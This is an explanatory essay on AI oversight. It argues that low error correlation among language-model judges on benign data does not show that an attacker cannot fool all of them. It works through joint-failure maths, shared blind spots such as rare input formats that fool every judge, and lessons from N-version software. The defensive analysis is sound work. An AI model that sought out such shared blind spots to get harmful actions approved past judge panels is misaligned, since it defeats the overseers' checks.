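# Why error correlation measured on benign data may not predict correlation under attack

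## Language-model judges and how their shared errors are measured

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that evaluates another model's output. Given a task and one or more responses, it returns a score, a preference, or a decision to approve or reject. Researchers use judges because models write text faster than people can read it. Judges grade answers on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and rank models on leaderboards. Some products also use a judge to check a response or an action before it goes through.

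Developers use some judge verdicts to train models. A developer can generate two responses to the same request, have a judge pick the better one, and then adjust a model to write more like the winner. The developer can also use the judge's score as a reward that the model learns to raise. A judge used in either way is called an AI labeller. Its mistakes can do more than distort a leaderboard, because the trained model may learn to produce whatever the labeller wrongly prefers.

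A panel is a set of judges whose verdicts the developer combines, by majority vote or by requiring all of them to approve. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the usual single large judge with a panel of smaller models from separate model families. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed the large judge, showed less bias towards output from a judge's own family, and cost less than a seventh as much.

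The argument for using judges from different developers depends on their errors being independent, meaning that one judge's failure on a response gives no clue about whether another will fail on it. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad responses. If their misses are independent, a panel that requires both to approve lets through 10% × 10% = 1% of bad responses, and adding a third such judge reduces this to 0.1%. Requiring unanimous approval also rejects more good responses. If each judge independently rejects 10% of them, a panel of three rejects 27%. Condorcet showed in 1785 that when jurors err independently and are each right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

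The arithmetic requires the judges' errors to be independent. People expect models from one developer to make overlapping errors because they share much of their training. They hope that models from different developers will make different errors, and this can be tested by measurement.

### Phi and the joint failure rate

To measure shared errors, an evaluator runs every judge on the same items, each with a trusted right answer, and records whether each verdict is right. In the studies below, the items are benign data, meaning inputs that nobody chose or altered to fool a judge. A judge's failure rate is the share of items on which its verdict is wrong. A joint failure occurs when all the judges in question are wrong on the same item.

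Take two invented judges, A and B, and 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each judge fails on 10% of the items. Independence would predict 10 joint failures, and the table has 40, so the joint failure rate is 4% instead of 1%. The usual summary of this excess is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two records of right and wrong:

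phi = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / √(A right × A wrong × B right × B wrong)

Here that comes to (840 × 40 − 60 × 60) / √(900 × 100 × 900 × 100) = 30,000 / 90,000, or 0.33. Phi is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same items. It is negative when each tends to be right where the other is wrong. The joint failure rate follows from phi and the two failure rates, p and q:

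joint failure rate = p × q + phi × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

For A and B this is 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.09 = 0.04, as in the table.

The effect of a given phi depends on the judges' failure rates. If two judges each fail on 1% of items and their errors have a phi of 0.1, they fail together on about 0.11% of items, roughly eleven times the rate independence predicts. The more accurate the judges, the more a modest correlation matters to anyone who estimates joint failures by multiplying the individual failure rates.

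Unequal failure rates also distort phi, as a table in *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) shows. Shin compared a leading commercial model acting as judge with a tiny specialised model, the auditor, on whether a behaviour such as flattery had surfaced in each of 720 replies. Both were right on 484 replies, only the auditor on 39, only the judge on 170, and neither on 27, which gives a phi of 0.097. Independent errors would have produced about 18 joint failures. But the auditor failed on 27% of the replies and the judge on 9%, and with rates so far apart phi cannot come near 1. Even if the auditor had been wrong on every reply the judge got wrong, phi at these failure rates would have been only 0.52. The evidence is also weaker because the reference labels came from another automatic judge.

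### The effective number of votes

A panel of nine judges has 36 pairs, and researchers usually condense these into a mean phi. They then convert the mean into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. Suppose that all k judges fail at the same rate p and that every pair has the same phi. The share of the panel that errs on an item then has variance p(1 − p)/k × [1 + (k − 1) × phi]. For n independent judges the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

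effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to account for respondents who resemble one another. For judges A and B it gives 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/phi, so a panel with a mean phi of 0.33 cannot exceed about three votes, however many judges of the same sort are added.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number summarises variance and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Ten judges worth 3.5 votes are therefore not interchangeable with three or four good ones. The derivation also assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, which is only approximately true of real panels.

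### Measurements on benign data

The widest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), mainly covers models answering questions, with judging as a side application. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often both picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

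The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is neither a phi coefficient nor a joint failure rate, which would measure how often both models fail. For two judges that can only approve or reject, the figure would always be 100%, because when both err they return the same wrong verdict. The pattern of which models share errors does carry over to judges. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did pairs in which both models were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. They also tested strong models as judges by using one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

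Accurate models agree a good deal simply because both are usually right, and a fair comparison has to remove that part. The metric of Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, does so. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, and it has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Unlike phi, CAPA distinguishes two models that make the same mistake from two that make different ones, but this distinction disappears for plain right-or-wrong verdicts. Judges A and B have an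 observed agreement of 88% and an expected agreement of 82%, so their CAPA is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, the same as their phi because their failure rates are equal.

Goel and colleagues applied the metric to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. In a separate test, nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. Student models trained on a weaker model's labels also improved more when the two models had been less similar before training. These results are correlations, and the researchers say they have not established a cause.

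Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority among 100 human annotators. The judges' failure rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and phi between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. At that mean, the nine judges amount to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas multiplying their failure rates, which assumes independent errors, gives an expected 0.04 such items in 1,000.

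Some of those 51 are arguable. Thirty-six come from the third of the items on which the human annotators disagreed most, and across all 51 an average of 35% of the annotators sided with the panel's wrong answer. A judge that disagrees with a narrow human majority has not failed in the same way as one that approves a dangerous action. But human disagreement does not explain all of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean phi dropped to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

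Choosing judges from different developers reduced shared errors much less than the argument for panels assumes. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer were barely more correlated than the rest, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors across developers among much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, yet their mean error correlation was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language-model judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision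 model's confident errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

Whether a correlated panel is worth using depends on the alternative. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent voting would have reached about 94%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, against 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. But the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its judges, despite being equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. An evaluator without labelled data can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can be a sensible choice.

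### From low correlation to a claim about attackers

Hossain and colleagues found a mean error correlation of 0.07 between leading commercial judges and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run), compared with 0.42 between commercial judges from different developers. Such a low correlation is a reasonable basis for assembling a mixed panel, and doing so raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

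Pairing a commercial judge with a small one reduces joint failures less than the two correlations suggest. On these data, the commercial judges failed on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%. With those averages, the formula above gives a joint failure rate of roughly 5.3% for two commercial judges and 4.8% for a commercial judge with a small one. The difference is small because a weak judge makes so many errors that many of them coincide with a strong judge's errors by chance.

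Hossain and colleagues also constructed a case in which correlation fell while the panel became less reliable. They reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of 2,000 response pairs but left the judges' votes unchanged. They picked pairs where judges with a strong position bias (a tendency to favour a response for its place in the prompt) already leaned towards the worse response. As the reversed share rose to 20%, the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the reliability of strong majorities fell to 79%. The construction shows that a change in which items a panel sees can push its measured independence and its reliability in opposite directions, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary data.

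Every correlation in this section is an average over items collected for another purpose. A developer who relies on a panel to stop bad output usually wants to draw a stronger conclusion, that because the judges err on different items, a person or model trying to get one bad response approved will find it hard to get past all of them. If every pair of judges on a panel had a phi near zero on a large and varied set of benign data, would that mean an attacker could not fool them all at once?

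## What independence means on average and against an attacker

A phi near zero shows that the judges' errors rarely coincide on the inputs that ordinary use supplies. An attacker supplies other inputs, so independence under attack needs its own definition. From here on, a failure means a judge approving a response it should have rejected, because that is the error an attacker wants. A phi computed over all errors also counts wrongful rejections, which do not help an attacker.

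### Independence on average

Average-case independence is a relation between judges and a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input. Judges A and B are independent on average over a distribution D if, for an input drawn from D,

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

For two judges, this is the same as a phi of zero on D. For a larger panel, the equation must hold for every group of judges in it.

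Two judges can satisfy the equation on one distribution and violate it on another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain why, using a pair of programs that watch a network for intruders. The derivation carries over to judges. Let a(x) be the probability that judge A fails on one particular input x, and b(x) the same for judge B. These probabilities can lie between 0 and 1 because a language model may return different verdicts on the same input at different times. If the judges run separately, both fail on x with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

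P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The covariance is positive when the inputs that A tends to miss are also the ones B tends to miss. It weights each input by its probability, so a new mix of inputs changes it even if neither judge changes. As Littlewood and Strigini note, attackers control the mix of attacks.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 actions that AI agents might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. The rules and one of the judges came close to average-case independence. The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 and the judge missed 10.5%, so independence predicts that 1.4% would get past both. The measured figure was 1.3%, or seven actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% did far worse as a pair, with 5.2% getting past both against a prediction of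 1.1%.

Yang limits this result to the three collections of actions in the study, because no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in the collection covering areas they did not target, such as cloud credentials and databases.

### Independence against an attacker

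Judges are adversarially independent only relative to a particular attacker. The description of that attacker has to state what they know about the judges, whether they see the verdicts, which inputs they can produce, and what budget of queries, computation or labour they have for each target. An input counts as reachable only if it still serves the attacker's purpose. For example, an attacker who wants a dangerous action approved gains nothing from an input that no longer contains the action.

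In its strict form, adversarial independence means that no input within the attacker's reach fools both judges. An average over inputs cannot establish this. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the same distinction for committees of AI validators that approve changes to computing infrastructure. It separates a guarantee about a single case, a guarantee averaged over a workload, and a uniform guarantee that holds for every admissible case. If attackers can choose cases after learning which models sit on the committee, they can submit rare, high-risk cases far more often than those cases arise in normal work. The workload average then no longer describes the cases the committee receives.

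The strict form requires more than independence in the usual sense. Two judges that independently miss 10% of ordinary bad responses still both miss 1% of them, so an attacker who can keep submitting ordinary bad responses will eventually find one that fools both. Judges with these failure rates avoid joint failures only if each catches everything the other misses, which gives a phi of −0.11, the lowest possible value at these rates. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about redundant software, where the ideal is that one version always works when the other fails.

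For a stated attacker and budget, the graded form requires that the rate of fooling both judges with one input be no higher than the product of the success rates against each judge alone. Suppose an attacker can fool judge A on 50% of targets and judge B on 40%. Under graded independence, the attacker can then fool both with a single input on at most 20% of targets. If the attacker manages 35%, the judges are not independent against that attacker, whatever their phi on benign data.

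The graded form measures what a second judge adds, not how safe the pair is. If an attacker can fool each judge separately on every target, the product of the two success rates is 100%, so the judges pass the test even if one input fools both every time. A claim of graded independence is therefore not very informative without the success rate against each judge.

The same defences can be independent against one attacker and not against another. Littlewood and Strigini describe several internet servers, any one of which can keep a service running. An attacker who has to guess a separate key for each of N servers needs about N times the effort of breaking into one. If the attacker finds a defect that opens all of them, the extra servers add almost no work. Effort is an alternative measure to success rates, and Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini use it to model redundant and diverse designs in *Diversity,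 Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*.

Some work in computer security uses a weaker definition. Littlewood and Strigini quote a paper that calls two methods independent if compromising one gives no information that makes the other easier to compromise. They object that this covers separation between the methods but leaves out other reasons both might fail. Two judges could meet the definition and still share a weakness, because an attacker who already has an input that fools both doesn't need to defeat one to learn how to defeat the other.

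Attacking each judge separately is also not enough to establish how often an attack on all of them together would succeed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports that an attack on a whole set of safeguards succeeded more often than the overlap between attacks on the individual safeguards had predicted.

### A shared blind spot that phi does not reveal

Suppose that judges A and B fail independently on 10% of bad responses, with one exception. There is a family of inputs on which both always fail, and it makes up one in a million of the bad responses in benign data. The resulting phi is easy to calculate:

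- Each judge's failure rate is 0.1 × 0.999999 + 0.000001 = 0.1000009.
- The joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.999999 + 0.000001 = 0.01000099.
- The product of the two failure rates is 0.01000018, so the excess is 0.00000081.
- Dividing the excess by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 gives a phi of 0.000009.

In general, if the family's share is e and the failure rate elsewhere is p, phi is about e × (1 − p)/p.

A random sample of 10,000 bad responses has a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of containing no member of the family. If one did appear, it would add one joint failure to the hundred or so that independent errors produce. At this sample size, the sampling error of phi is about 0.01, more than a thousand times the 0.000009 that the evaluator would need to detect. That error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so distinguishing such a small phi from zero would take roughly 50 billion labelled items.

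Even a more common family could go undetected. If it made up one in a thousand bad responses, 10,000 items would contain about ten of its members, and phi would be about 0.009, which is still within the sampling error. An evaluator who read the 110 or so joint failures might notice that ten of them looked alike, but would have no reason to read them based on the correlation alone.

An attacker who can produce members of the family fools both judges every time, so the strict form of adversarial independence fails completely. The graded form still holds, but only because this attacker also fools each judge alone every time. It fails against a less capable attacker. Suppose the attacker can turn only half of their targets into members of the family and submits the other half unaltered. They fool A on 50% + 5% = 55% of targets, and B on the same share. Under graded independence they would fool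 both on at most about 30% of targets, but they fool both on 50.5%.

The example proves that judges can share a blind spot even when phi is near zero, but not that real judges do. An attacker would still have to find the blind spot, and the effort needed depends on how they search.

### Correlated errors that an attacker cannot use

Conversely, judges whose errors are strongly correlated on benign data can be independent against an attacker. Suppose that 10% of the bad responses in benign data are ambiguous, meaning careful people would disagree about whether to reject them. Each judge fails half the time on these and 1% of the time on the rest, which are clearly bad. Within each group, the judges' errors are independent.

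Each judge then fails on 5.9% of the responses overall. Both fail on 2.5%, compared with the 0.35% expected if their errors were independent. Phi is 0.39, about the mean in Kohli's panel. This correlation arises entirely because the ambiguous items are hard for both judges.

An attacker who wants a clearly dangerous action approved cannot use the ambiguous items, because they do not contain that action. If the attacker's alterations fool judges A and B on 20% of clearly bad targets each, for unrelated reasons, and a single altered input fools both on 4%, the judges meet the graded definition exactly. The benign phi of 0.39 does not contradict this, because the benign data contain none of the altered inputs.

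This conclusion depends on what the attacker can do to a clear case. If they can make it look ambiguous to the judges, each judge fails on half of the disguised cases and both fail on a quarter, compared with one in ten thousand for undisguised clear cases. The judges would still pass the graded test, since a quarter is the product of two halves, but the pair would offer little protection. An evaluator who finds that correlation comes from ambiguous items also needs to check whether an attacker can create the ambiguity.

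Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation between real judges comes from shared difficulty, partly because they measure difficulty in different ways. In Kohli's panel, human disagreement explained only a small part of the correlation. Yang sorted actions by a difficulty score computed without the two judges under comparison. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the score and on whether referring an action to a human counted as a miss. Yang adds that the rest could reflect difficulty that the score missed, so it is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

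### What phi leaves open

Suppose an attack raises two judges' failure rates to 70% each on the same set of altered inputs. Judge A is still right on 30% of them and so is judge B. In the best case for the defender, they are right on different inputs, and at least one of them catches 60%. The other 40% fool both. No phi measured earlier can change this, because the bound follows from the two failure rates alone. In general, if the judges fail at rates p and q on the same inputs,

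joint failure is at least p + q − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q

Maurice Fréchet derived these limits, which now carry his name. They leave less and less room for independence to help as the attack gets stronger:

| Each judge's failure rate | Lowest possible joint failure | Joint failure if independent | Highest possible joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
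| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |

Adding judges helps only while some of them still resist the attack. With k judges, the rate at which all of them fail together is at least the sum of their individual failure rates minus (k − 1). For nine judges that each fail on 95% of the altered inputs, that is at least 55%. The bound requires that all the judges see the same inputs. If an attacker fools one judge with one set of inputs and another judge with a different set, the two failure rates don't show whether any single input fools both.

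The upper limit is also what kept phi well below 1 in Shin's comparison of two judges with unequal failure rates. For p smaller than q, the highest possible phi is

√(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

Yang therefore also reports each phi as a fraction of this maximum, which is very low when one judge is much better than the other. Suppose a strong judge fails on 0.1% of bad responses, a weak one fails on 10%, and the weak judge catches nothing that the strong one misses. Phi is then only 0.095, which a reader could easily mistake for near-independence.

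When a judge makes no errors, phi is undefined because its formula divides by zero. This can happen when an evaluator tests a good judge on a few hundred easy items. Recording the missing value as 0 would treat a lack of information as evidence of independence. If a judge makes no errors on 500 items, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.6%. Similarly, He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim that a committee approves something unsafe only once in a million cases. Supporting that claim would take about three million items with no joint failures.

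Phi also describes only pairs, so a panel of three or more judges can have a phi of zero between every two members and still not be independent. The table below shows three invented panels of three judges. Each judge fails on 10% of 1,000 items, and any two judges in a panel fail together on exactly ten items, as independence requires.

| | No judge fails | One fails | Two fail | All three fail |
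|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel 1** | 729 | 243 | 27 | 1 |
| **Panel 2** | 730 | 240 | 30 | 0 |
| **Panel 3** | 720 | 270 | 0 | 10 |

Only Panel 1 is fully independent. If all three judges must approve, Panel 3 lets through ten times as many bad responses as Panel 1, and Panel 2 lets through none. The formula for effective votes returns three for every panel, because its only inputs are the number of judges and the mean phi. He and Yu make the general point that committees with the same failure rates and pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often many members make the same mistake at once.

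The same problem arises in finance, where a bank wants to know how likely its investments are to suffer extreme losses together. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), argue that ordinary correlation is a natural measure for normally distributed risks but that risk managers also need other measures of dependence. One of these is tail dependence, the probability that one quantity exceeds a high threshold given that the other does, in the limit as the threshold rises. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, their tail dependence is zero, so when one exceeds a high enough threshold, the other almost never does. Under a joint Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the same correlation gives a tail dependence of about 0.25. Even at a correlation of zero, it is about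 0.08.

Judges that return scores fail together when they all give a very high score to the same bad response. Two pairs of judges might have equally correlated scores on ordinary responses but differ widely in how often this happens. An attacker looks for extreme scores, but most benign data come from the middle of the range, where the two pairs look alike.

### When benign data do limit an attack

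Benign data do limit an attack if the attacker's inputs are not too different from ordinary ones. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in benign data and Q(x) its probability among the attacker's inputs. Suppose that for some number M,

Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every input x

Adding up both sides over all the inputs on which the judges fail together gives

joint failure rate under attack ≤ M × joint failure rate on benign data

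The bound requires no assumption about how the judges work or whether their errors are independent. If the judges fail together on 1% of benign inputs and no input is more than five times as likely under attack (M = 5), the attacker fools both at most 5% of the time. The bound is uninformative once M reaches 1 divided by the benign joint failure rate, which is 100 in this case. Readers can't compute the bound if an evaluator publishes only phi, because it depends on the joint failure rate.

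M is finite for some attackers. Suppose an attacker can only ask a model for n ordinary responses to the same request and submit one of them. The probability that a given response appears among the n is at most n times its ordinary probability, so M is at most n, however well the attacker chooses. With 20 responses and an ordinary joint failure rate of 1%, the joint failure rate under attack is at most 20%. An attacker who could recognise a response that fools both judges would find one among the 20 about 18% of the time, so the bound is close to what they could achieve.

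An evaluator can often do better by measuring joint failures separately for each type of input, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for intrusion detectors. Suppose that benign data consist of three types, with the following joint failure rates:

| Type of input | Share of benign data | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.5% |
| Unusual | 9% | 1% |
| Rare | 1% | 20% |

The average joint failure rate is 0.74%. An attacker who submits only the rare type makes those inputs 100 times as common, so M is 100 and the bound is 74%. But if the attacker's inputs are typical of their type, the joint failure rate cannot exceed 20%, the rate for the worst type, whatever mix they submit. The rates for each type therefore give a tighter limit than the average, and they also show the developer which type needs attention. The 20% limit no longer holds if the attacker picks the worst examples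 within a type or writes something that belongs to none of the types.

An attacker who writes their own inputs can produce text that nobody would write in ordinary use. P(x) is then zero or close to it, so no useful M limits the ratio of Q(x) to P(x). In the example of the one-in-a-million family, an attacker who submits only members of the family makes them a million times as common, so M is at least a million. Multiplying that by a joint failure rate of 1% gives a bound far above 100%, so it places no limit on the joint failure rate under attack.

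The evaluator cannot estimate M from the benign sample either. If a kind of input does not appear among 10,000 random items, its share is probably below 0.03%, but the evaluator cannot tell how far below. For an attacker who submits only inputs of that kind, M could be 3,300 or several billion.

A developer can limit the inputs that reach the judges. The procedure that He and Yu propose checks whether each request falls within the domain on which the developer calibrated the committee, and refers it elsewhere if it does not. This keeps out unfamiliar requests, provided the attacker cannot fool the check. It does not control how often the attacker submits a rare request that the domain includes. If one in a million ordinary requests is of a kind that fools every judge on the committee, an attacker who knows about that kind can submit it every time.

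## Why separately built judges can fail on the same input

One might expect judges trained separately by different companies to have separate weaknesses. Engineers made the same assumption about software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. Airbus ran two separately written programs in the A310's slat and flap controls, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the lights red.

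Advocates estimated the reliability of such a system by multiplying the failure rates of its versions, as developers now do for panels of judges. Some argued that each version could therefore be less reliable than a single program needed to be. One proposal even involved buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine and told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Before accepting a program, the researchers ran it on 200 random tests, using a different set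 for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

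Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in all, so if the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

Knight and Leveson traced the shared failures they examined to mistakes that several programmers had made independently. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. In a million random tests, this omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Random testing therefore triggered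 the shared failure only 37 times, but someone who had worked out which inputs cause it could trigger it every time.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Its result was also controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some proponents of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method could be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) later concluded in their review, *Modeling software design diversity*, that using different versions does improve reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much and that the assumption of independence is untenable.

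### Some inputs are hard for every version

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Consider all the versions that programmers might write for one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. This is also the probability that a version picked at random fails on x. The probability that two versions fail together follows in three steps:

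1. Pick two versions separately at random. Since neither choice affects the other, both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
2. Average over the inputs that occur in use. One version fails with probability equal to the mean of θ(x), and both fail with probability equal to the mean of θ(x)².
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Rearranging gives

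P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if the two versions failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every input that occurs is equally difficult. Two versions picked in this way therefore fail together more often than the first term predicts, except in that case, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

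The same derivation applies to judges picked at random from all those that current training methods might produce. Judges can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when no input is very difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, 98.98% of inputs cause no software version to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. An average version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about four inputs in 100 million, but the formula gives six in a million, roughly 145 times as many. The corresponding phi is only 0.03.

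Adding more judges helps least on the hardest inputs. Suppose that each input in the hardest 1% fools 90% of possible judges, and every other input fools 5%. A judge picked at random then fails on 5.85% of inputs. If two randomly picked judges fail on an input, a third fails on it with a probability of 70%, because most inputs that fool two judges come from the hard 1%. All three judges fail on 0.74% of inputs, compared with 0.02% if their failures were independent.

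Adding judges to a majority vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on inputs that fool more than half of all possible judges. In this example, the majority's failure rate approaches 1% rather than zero as the panel grows.

The formula describes an average over all the pairs of versions that someone might pick, so a particular pair can fail together less often than independent versions would, for instance if the two fail on entirely different inputs. The model is also difficult to apply to a real system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as essentially conceptual, since engineers can rarely estimate how much difficulty varies from input to input.

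The value of θ(x) does not depend on how often x occurs, so an attacker who chooses the inputs can replace the average in the second step with the value of θ at the hardest input they know.

### Building judges by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that teams develop by different methods. Method A then has its own difficulty function, θA(x), and method B has θB(x). If a developer picks one version from each, the same steps give

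P(both fail) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

This has the same form as the covariance formula for two particular judges, except that each θ is an average over every judge a method might produce. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and a pair with one judge from each method will then fail together less often than independence predicts.

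Mixing methods also has an advantage that does not depend on a negative covariance. Because (θA(x) − θB(x))² is never negative, θA(x) × θB(x) is never more than the average of θA(x)² and θB(x)². The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is therefore no higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A judges and a pair of B judges. It can still be higher than the rate for the better of those two pairs, for example if method B produces much weaker judges than method A.

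A negative covariance on benign data does not rule out a shared blind spot. Suppose a developer trains judge A mainly on computer code and judge B mainly on prose, and neither can handle a format that makes up one in 10,000 benign items. Their failures are independent within each type of input:

| Type of input | Share of benign data | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
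| Prose | 49.99% | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| Rare format | 0.01% | 95% | 95% | 90.25% |
| **All benign data** | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.37% |

If the judges failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 1.0%. The measured rate is only 0.37%, and phi is slightly negative at −0.07. Each judge does make up for the other's weakness on 99.99% of the inputs, and an evaluator would conclude from these figures that this holds in general. But an attacker who submits only the rare format gets past both judges 90% of the time.

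Random sampling is a poor way to find this problem, as it was for the one-in-a-million family in the earlier example. An evaluator would need about 300,000 random items to collect 30 examples of the format, but one who already suspected the format could write 30 examples and see both judges fail on about 27.

### From accidental faults to deliberate attacks

Knight, Leveson, Eckhardt and Lee studied programs that fail by accident. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the same models apply to security, where probability describes the defender's uncertainty about when an attack will come and whether it will succeed. They answered the objection that probability doesn't apply to attacks because attacks are deliberate. They compared it with an earlier argument that software failures are not random because a faulty program fails every time it receives the same input. In both cases the cause is not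 random, but the people running the system still do not know what will happen next.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that once attackers discover a security hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. They therefore suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion separately from what follows. The same distinction applies to a panel of judges. Finding a type of input that fools every judge may take a great deal of work, but submitting more inputs of that type takes very little. A joint failure rate on benign inputs reflects neither how much work the search takes nor how often the attacker can reuse the result.

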